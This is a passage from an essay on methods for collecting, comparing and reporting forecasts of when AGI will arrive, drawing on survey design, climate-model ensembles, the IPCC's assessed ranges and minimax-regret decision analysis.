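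The forecasters conceded several smaller points. A graph they had posted on social media did not represent a typical run of the model, and they had not made clear that their "exponential" case sped up once AI began to help with research, or that they had adjusted the RE-Bench forecast by judgement. They paid the critic $500 for finding the mistakes. They first said the critique would not significantly change their overall median, but later added that it plausibly would.

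Another participant in the discussion suspected that the forecasters had adjusted the parameters until the model matched their intuitions. This person argued that if the result depends so heavily on a curve and parameters chosen by feel, one "might as well draw the graph by hand". Lifland accepted that the number of free parameters was a reason for distrust, but said that the model had also influenced the forecasters' views. Kokotajlo had moved his own forecast to 2028 largely because of it.

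The critic was right that the data could not support one curve over the others. But the data could not support strictly exponential growth over long periods either, and a forecaster has to use some curve. METR's finding that horizons have grown faster since 2024 doesn't show which curve is right, because a single speed-up looks much like the start of a steady shrinking in doubling times. The forecasters could have addressed much of the criticism by publishing a separate date for each curve, since their combined distribution hid how much depended on the 45%.

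The project's next model, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, represents more of the process behind the growth. It calculates how many experiments a company can run from its computing power and its coding labour, both human and AI. "Research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, determines how much the company learns from them. The resulting better algorithms, together with more hardware, raise "effective compute", which allows AI to do more of the coding and research. The model repeats this loop until AI reaches the level of an automated coder. The date when this happens is the forecast. The model does not settle the argument about the curve, because somebody still has to decide how much effective compute each further doubling of the time horizon requires.

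A designed ensemble would run several such structures side by side. The review of earlier work in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) shows that there is work to build on. Eth and Davidson explore whether better software alone could make AI progress accelerate, while Erdil and Barnett argue that automating AI research alone probably won't. Other researchers model feedback between AI and the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues plan to extend their model to separate research sectors for software, hardware and data. These models were built to answer different questions, so someone would have to adapt them to predict the same event before comparing their dates.

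*From AGI to ASI* (2026) proposes something close to this. It recommends combining models of how the main quantities in AI progress affect one another, simulating a range of futures, and updating each model's plausibility as data arrive. It also recommends weighting the models in a statistically sound way, which will be difficult while there are few outcomes to compare them with.

Higgins, Du and Smith (2018), in *On the Design and use of Ensembles of Multi-model Simulations for Forecasting*, tested how many outcomes such weights need. They built four imperfect models of a simple chaotic equation, which let them generate as many outcomes as they liked. With 2,048 past forecasts and outcomes, the weights were stable. With 40, they varied widely, and useful models sometimes got little or no weight. The settings that turned each model's runs into probabilities also became unreliable, which often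 reduced skill by about one bit, equivalent to halving the probability given to what happened. For AGI there are no outcomes, so for now it is safer to show each structure's result separately than to hide arbitrary weights in one average.

### Survey people chosen by a rule

A survey with a stated rule for invitations avoids some of the filters that affect published forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the largest survey of AI researchers in the inventory, the AI Impacts survey of October 2023. The organisers invited people who had published in the previous year at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They contacted over 20,000 people, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%.

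The organisers paid participants and gave few hints about the content beforehand, to discourage people from taking part only because they had strong views on the subject. They compared response rates across groups of researchers and found that most were similar. Only 7.6% of participants had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so enthusiasts for that question did not dominate the sample. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it, and over 90% of those who saw any given question answered it.

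These checks are much better than anything available for a collection of published dates, but they can't show what the 85% who didn't respond believe. If half of the participants expect some event before 2047, they make up 7.5% of everyone invited. The true share could be anywhere from 7.5%, if no non-respondents agree with them, to 92.5%, if all of them do. The similar response rates make such extremes implausible, but people who dismiss the whole question may be spread across every group the organisers compared, so comparing response rates could miss them.

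The organisers assigned different versions of the questions at random, so they could measure how the wording affected the answers. Some participants named the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, while others gave the chance that it would happen within a set period, such as 10, 20 or 50 years. For machines that outperform people at every task, the median wait was 17 years with the first version and 34 with the second. The published date of 2047 combines answers to both versions.

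The gap is even larger between that date and the date for full automation of labour, which was 2116. The first question was about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second was about machines that could do so for every occupation. Both were about feasibility, not adoption. The second date was more than sixty years later in all three surveys in the series, from 2016, 2022 and 2023. The two events should happen at nearly the same time, since an occupation is made up of tasks or is itself a complex task.

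Grace and colleagues don't know why the two questions produced different dates. Only the question about tasks told participants to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and participants also had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles to automation. If so, neither date is clearly the participants' real opinion.

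Tom Adamczewski later combined the answers to both questions. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* (Grilo, 2025) reports that the median expert in that analysis gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of the experts gave chances from 1% to 60% for 2048. Adamczewski also found that people had reported the earlier date, for tasks, far more widely than the later one. The survey's organisers took care to avoid selection, but compilers who copy only 2047, as the inventory of late 2026 does, introduce it by choosing one of the survey's results.

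The inventory also needs a correction, because it lists no funder for this survey. The published paper lists two funders, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That means at least five of the thirteen entries are linked to Coefficient Giving, including all three with dates after January 2035. Without those five, the median of the remaining dates would be December 2030. Coefficient Giving has evidently not funded only forecasts with early dates, but the late end of the list depends heavily on its funding.

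A survey samples opinions, not possible futures. Adding participants gives a more precise estimate of the average opinion, but that average can still be wrong if the participants share the same errors. Grace and colleagues note that the uncertainty band on their graph is narrower for 2023 than for 2022 because nearly four times as many people took part, not because the predictions had converged.

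The rule for invitations also determines whose opinions the survey measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to progress as much in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters. A larger sample of either group would not have removed this difference. A designer who wants both views has to invite both groups and report their answers separately, and could add others, such as economists, who are largely missing from the published forecasts.

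### Commission what is missing

Climate and weather researchers have long run planned comparisons between models. Higgins and colleagues contrast an "ensemble of convenience", collected from forecasts that groups made for their own purposes, with an ensemble that groups create together under an agreed design. Their example is ENSEMBLES, a European project in which seven seasonal forecasting models each made nine runs from slightly different starting conditions. The groups repeated this for four starting dates a year, so that every model was tested on the same cases.

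People who forecast AI progress could copy a feature of *WP-MIP* (2026), a comparison of conventional and AI weather models. Participating centres make 122 ten-day forecasts, one starting every three days in 2024, and they do this twice. In the first set, each centre starts from its own estimate of the current weather. In the second, all centres start from the same estimate, supplied by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, so any remaining disagreement must come from the models.

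Suppose three teams with models of AI progress did the same for the arrival of an automated coder. Each would run its model once with its own inputs and once with a common set, including the same current time horizon and the same projection of computing power. The results might look like this:

| Team | Median with its own inputs | Median with common inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2029 | 2031 |
| B | 2033 | 2032 |
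| C | 2041 | 2034 |

The range shrinks from twelve years to three, so most of the disagreement in this invented case comes from the inputs, and the teams could reduce it by improving their data. If the range had stayed at twelve years, they would need to argue about their equations instead. Nobody could tell these two situations apart from the published dates alone. The smaller range would not be evidence that the forecasts had become more accurate, because an error in the shared inputs would affect every model.

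The teams would also need to agree on a definition of the event, a cut-off date for evidence, and several scenarios, such as no slowdown, a two-year pause and a halving of the growth in computing power. Every team should run every scenario. Otherwise the spreads will not be comparable, as happened with the high-emissions scenario in CMIP3. Running all the combinations also matters because, as an openDemocracy article on climateprediction.net explains, different sources of uncertainty interact. Natural variability, for example, may differ from one climate model to another. Similarly, a pause might delay AGI by two years in one AI forecasting model and by much longer in another where it interrupts a feedback loop.

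Each team could also submit several versions of its model. Daniel Williamson, a statistician at the University of Exeter, proposed this for climate centres, with each version tuned by a different strategy. Gavin (2016), in *Tuning in to climate models*, endorses the idea as a way to represent more structural uncertainty. The same post mentions a German group that tuned its model to avoid a climate sensitivity of 7 °C. Gavin thinks other evidence probably justified this, but anyone who saw only the final version would not have known that a reasonable-looking model could have such a high sensitivity.

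For AI, a team might submit its preferred model together with the versions that give the earliest and latest dates while still fitting the data about as well. This would take much less work than building new models, since modellers usually try many versions before they settle on one. The extra versions should be grouped under the team's name so that nobody counts them as separate opinions. They would still leave out whatever the team has never considered. To cover that, the organisers would have to pay somebody to build a model for one of the gaps in the grid of structural possibilities. Sceptics who have explained their views only in words would be good candidates, perhaps working with an experienced modeller.

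Sarma and colleagues recommend that people outside the original teams test influential models by challenging the main assumptions, showing how the results change with different ones, and comparing predictions with events as they happen. They observe that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce these models' results or find errors in their code. They want this work spread across universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships, and done by institutions independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The $500 paid to the critic of the *AI 2027* model suggests that a motivated outsider can find mistakes cheaply. But that critic chose which model to examine, and a less famous one might have attracted no critic.

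No organisation appears to have started such a comparison for models of AI progress, with several teams using the same inputs and scenarios. *From AGI to ASI* proposes one, and the conditional questions in METR and the Forecasting Research Institute's pilot survey cover part of what it would. A small first round would need only a few of the teams that already have models, one carefully defined event and two or three scenarios. Its organisers should let teams object to the protocol in writing and submit an additional forecast on their own terms, because a rule that every team must follow could exclude the same possibility from every result.

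## State the result without claiming more than the forecasts support

Most people will see only a sentence or two in a policy paper or news story about a collection of forecasts. If those sentences describe the collection as a random sample, readers will draw conclusions the forecasts cannot support.

### Sentences that treat the list as a sample

Seven of the ten dated entries in the inventory of late 2026 fall before 2040. The statement "70% of forecasts put AGI before 2040" would be a correct count, but many readers would take it to mean that AGI has a 70% chance of arriving before 2040, or that 70% of the people who have studied the question expect it by then. The count shows neither, and it depends on which entries were included.

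| Entries counted | Share before 2040 |
|---|---|
| All ten with dates | 70% |
| Without the two from AI developers | 63% |
| Only the three surveys | 0% |
| Without the five linked to Coefficient Giving | 100% |

Claims about agreement can go wrong in the same way. Sarma and colleagues rate specific dates as a weak signal and advise decision-makers to treat them as tentative. Yet they state in their closing principles that "the range of estimates has also narrowed", which depends on the estimates being compared. In the AI Impacts survey, the gap between the median for machines that outperform people at every task and the median for full automation of labour fell from 104 years in 2022 to 69 years in 2023. But the gap between Metaculus and the survey grew slightly and changed direction. Metaculus's 2020 median was about ten years later than the 2022 survey's median for tasks, and its early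 2026 median was about 14 years earlier than the 2023 survey's. Naming the estimates and their dates would let readers see which comparison was made.

Surveys can support statements about proportions, but only of the people who answered. The "experts" in the title of Grilo's 2025 article, *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, are participants in a survey that 15% of the invited researchers answered. The article usefully corrected a one-sided picture of that survey, but "the median participant" would have been more accurate than "experts".

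Averaging the forecasts of a few well-known experts is also risky. In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord shows three experts' probability distributions from 2023 and says "you could do a lot worse" than a mixture of them, which averages their probabilities for each year. If three experts give chances of 80%, 50% and 20% that AGI will arrive by 2035, the mixture gives 50%. Adding two colleagues of the first expert who agree with him would raise it to 62%, although nobody had learned anything new. Ord's claim is modest, and his graph does show how much the three distributions overlap. But anyone who reports the mixture as a probability has to justify weighting those three people equally and leaving out everyone else.

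A single year can mislead even when it accurately summarises one person's forecast. Ord reproduces Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10% chance that it will take more than 25 years. Ord thinks almost everyone would understand "four years" as "between three and five". He also expects some people to call the forecasters discredited if 2027 passes uneventfully, because so many media outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction rather than an illustrative scenario.

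The table rewords four common kinds of sentence.

| Instead of | Write |
|---|---|
| "70% of forecasts put AGI before 2040." | "The ten dated forecasts range from 2027 to 2050, and all three surveys give dates after 2040." |
| "Forecasts agree that AGI is getting closer, so it probably is." | "Surveys, platforms and models have all moved to earlier dates, but their makers were following the same AI systems." |
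| "Kokotajlo predicts AGI in 2030." | "Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance by 2030 and a 10% chance that it will take more than 25 years." |
| "Forecasters don't expect a slowdown." | "No dated model on the grid of possibilities assumes a deliberate slowdown." |

### How the IPCC replaced the range of its models

The reworded sentences are accurate, but a policymaker can't learn from them how likely early AGI is. The IPCC had the same problem with climate models and handled it by adding expert judgement.

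In a 2012 *Nature Geoscience* paper quoted by the climate science blog Science of Doom, Daniel Rowlands and colleagues describe the range for warming by 2100 in the IPCC's 2007 assessment as "explicitly subjectively assessed". The range ran from 40% below the average of the CMIP3 climate models to 60% above it, so an average of 3 °C would give a range of 1.8 to 4.8 °C. The IPCC called this range "likely", meaning a probability above 66%, which left up to about a one-in-three chance that warming would fall outside it. Its experts drew on evidence that included simpler climate models and estimates of how strongly the carbon cycle would amplify warming.

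In 2007 the IPCC judged the uncertainty to be wider than the spread of the models. In 2021, when some of the newer models projected too much warming, it used observed warming and its own estimate of climate sensitivity to set a range narrower than the models' spread.

Both ranges are claims that experts have to defend, not statements about what share of the models reached a given temperature. One possible objection, from Science of Doom, is that a short stretch of observations is a poor filter for models. Suppose the true long-run average temperature is 14.5 °C, but the last decade happened to average 13.7 °C. A rule that keeps only models within 1 °C of the last decade's average would accept a model that gives 13.0 °C and reject one that gives 15.0 °C, even though the rejected model is closer to the true average.

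A longer record weakens that objection, but another remains. Science of Doom also quotes a 2007 paper by Jeffrey Kiehl, who asked how models with very different sensitivities could all reproduce the warming of the 20th century. He found that the more sensitive models tended to have a smaller total push towards warming, because they assumed more cooling from particles in the air. A model can therefore match past warming and still be wrong about the future. Critics can raise such points and the experts can answer them because an assessed range comes with reasons, whereas nobody ever gave a reason why the raw range of the models should equal the uncertainty.

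Someone summarising AI forecasts can keep the same separation between what the list contains and what they conclude from it. For the inventory of late 2026, the description might read:

> Ten of the thirteen listed forecasts of AGI and similar events give dates, which range from 2027 to 2050. The three surveys give 2047 or later, two of them on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. The other seven give 2035 or earlier. The forecasts define the event differently, and at least five, including all three surveys, have links to one funder.

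A separate paragraph, labelled as judgement, could then put the chance of AGI, as defined by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, at between 20% and 50% by 2040. The lower figure would be based on the panel's own answers, which imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039. The range would go higher because progress in programming outran the panel's forecast. Readers might object that progress in programming is weak evidence about other work, and the summariser would need to answer them. Copying the IPCC's −40% and +60% would not answer that objection, because the reasons for those percentages concern the climate.

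### Keep every credible model and compare regrets

Some economists think decision-makers can manage without such probabilities. Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021), in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, propose treating each credible climate model as possibly right and keeping the full set of projections.

A quantity is partially identified if the data and the accepted assumptions narrow it to a set of values but not to a single value. For example, if half of the participants in the AI Impacts survey expect an event, the share of all invited researchers who expect it could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. Inviting more people would not narrow that range if the response rate stayed the same. Assuming that non-respondents think like respondents would reduce it to 50%, but only for readers who believe the assumption. Stronger assumptions make conclusions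 more precise but less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility".

Manski and colleagues object to averaging forecasts because there is no compelling reason to weight them equally, and weighting them unequally requires a link between past accuracy and future skill that nobody has established. They add that averages succeed partly because of algebra. Suppose two forecasts give 2030 and 2040, and the event happens in 2044. Their squared errors are 196 and 16, which average 106. The average forecast, 2035, has a squared error of only 81. The squared error of the average forecast can never exceed the average squared error of the individual forecasts, so beating that average is not evidence of skill. In this example, the average forecast still does worse than the forecast of 2040.

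A summary can also claim too much by reporting only where ranges overlap. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, a later paper by Manski, gives a hypothetical example in which data from three clinicians put patients' chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true chance is the same for all three groups of patients and each range is certain to contain it, it must be between 50% and 60%. Ranges from forecasting models are not certain to contain the true value. If three models give 2027–2035, 2030–2045 and 2033–2060, and any one of them may be the right one, the possible dates run from 2027 to 2060, even though the overlap of 2033–2035 looks like a precise consensus.

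Manski and colleagues use minimax regret to choose a policy given such a set of futures. A policy's regret in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the best policy for that future. They find each policy's largest regret across the listed futures, then choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In their climate example, the policies are different paths of emissions cuts and the futures are six climate models.

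In a simple example, we can prepare for AGI now or wait, and AGI can arrive early or late. Preparing now leads to a loss of 3 in either case. Waiting leads to a loss of 10 if AGI arrives early and no loss if it arrives late.

| Action | Cost if early | Cost if late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

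The rule favours acting, because the worst regret from acting is 3 and the worst from waiting is 7. Now suppose someone points out a future that nobody had modelled, in which hasty regulation entrenches a few large companies and blocks useful defences. (Sarma and colleagues mention both dangers when arguing against giving early dates too much weight.) In this future, the regret is 9 for acting and zero for waiting. The worst regret from acting is now 9, which is higher than the 7 from waiting, so the rule favours waiting.

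So the recommendation depends on which futures are on the list. Listing the same model ten times makes no difference, which is an advantage over averaging. But adding one future can reverse the choice, however unlikely that future seems, because the rule ignores likelihood. Manski and colleagues acknowledge that such an analysis covers only "known unknowns". A gap in a collection of forecasts therefore matters at least as much for this rule as for an average.

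The reversal is less abrupt if a government can do part of the preparation, with costs and benefits that scale with the share it does. In the example with two futures, doing 70% of the preparation gives the smallest worst regret, 2.1. Adding the third future lowers the best share to about 44%. Manski similarly recommends dividing treatments among patients because a mixture limits the damage from either mistake.

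The rule's choice also depends on which actions are listed. Suppose the example with two futures also included a gamble that loses 20 if AGI comes early and gains 5 if it comes late. The gamble's worst regret would be 17, so the rule would reject it. But the gamble would be the best action in the late future, which would raise the worst regret of acting to 8 while the worst regret of waiting stayed at 7. Adding the gamble would therefore switch the rule's choice from acting to waiting.

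### The objection that every choice implies a probability

Bayesian decision theorists, who assign a probability to each possible future and choose the action with the best average result, object that avoiding probabilities only hides them. If *p* is the chance that AGI comes early in the example with two futures, the average loss is 10*p* from waiting and 3 from acting. Acting has the smaller average loss if *p* is above 30%, so a government that acts is behaving as if it believed *p* was that high. It might as well state its probability and let people challenge it.

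The third future strengthens the objection. Suppose the government has good reason to assign a 1% chance to that future, 50% to early AGI and 49% to late AGI. The average cost is then about 3.1 for acting and 5 for waiting, but waiting is still the minimax-regret choice.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem supports the Bayesian side. Under the theorem, anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if they had assigned probabilities and were maximising expected utility. Manski replies in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that these probabilities are mathematical constructs inferred from a pattern of hypothetical choices and need not reflect anything real. A single decision reveals even less. The government's decision shows that it acted as if *p* was at least 30%, but not that it has evidence for 30% or any other figure.

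That reply answers the charge of hidden beliefs, but it does not justify ignoring a well-supported 1% probability. Minimax regret makes most sense when nobody can credibly say which of the listed futures is more likely. Manski claims only that it is a reasonable way to choose. He writes that nobody can show a particular choice is optimal if no action is at least as good as the others in every future.

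A summariser can often avoid the dispute by reporting the break-even probability and comparing it with the forecasts. In the example with two futures, it is 30%. If "early" means before 2040, the expert panel's rough 20% chance by 2039 favours waiting, while Kokotajlo's median of 2030 favours acting. The forecasts use different definitions, but the disagreement is still worth investigating because they support different decisions. If preparation cost 1 instead of 3, the break-even probability would be 10% and both forecasts would favour acting, so the government would not need to decide which was right.

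### Plan for several dates

Sarma and colleagues recommend something similar without the arithmetic. They want governments to use forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools" and ask how to prepare for a range of futures, instead of trying to settle when AGI will arrive. Defence planners already prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible, would have serious consequences and requires preparation.

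This approach separates policies that are useful whenever AGI arrives from those that depend on the date. For Sarma and colleagues, the first category includes expertise in testing AI systems, monitoring of their abilities, and forums for international coordination. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI may come soon, while a wait-and-see policy on retraining workers assumes it will come later. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to state such assumptions openly and revisit them as evidence arrives.

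They also suggest events that should prompt a review, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Elsewhere they warn against treating such events as automatic trip wires, because AI has already passed several remarkable milestones without any dramatic change in policy. A plan can follow both pieces of advice if an event triggers a review rather than a particular response. The plan should name who will hold the review, because it is easy to skip if nobody is responsible for it.

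Whether a policy is useful in every scenario also depends on which scenarios are listed. Sarma and colleagues concede that if AGI arrives within the next few years, many of the preparations they describe will not be ready in time. They also recognise that the danger of preparing too little can be used to justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. Forecasts would help more with these choices if they were conditional on policy, because a government can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular measure would change that chance.

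Ord argues that everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of years because so many well-informed people disagree about the date. Disagreement is a good reason for a wide distribution, but agreement among the published forecasts would not by itself justify a narrow one. Ord also argues that individual forecasters such as Kokotajlo have wide distributions themselves, which would still apply if the forecasts agreed.

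Ord warns policymakers against two mistakes. One is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to go away, which probably won't happen until AGI is nearly here. He wants governments to hedge more against early AGI, and he wants people already working on AI risks to take on more projects that need five years or longer.

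Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, lists "choosing a plan that minimises regret" among the errors Ord sees. Ord means that people avoid long projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AGI made the work obsolete, even when the project is the better choice on average. He is not criticising the minimax rule. He also thinks individuals can specialise rather than hedge against every date, as long as governments and the wider community make sure somebody is working on each plausible period.

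Ord's example is a book that takes about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving before then, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. On Kokotajlo's forecast, which is for a somewhat different event, it would keep roughly half. If a book that takes effect in time would be worth three times as much as its author's best short project, the book is the better choice on either forecast, unless the short project is much more valuable if done now, while few people work on the problem.
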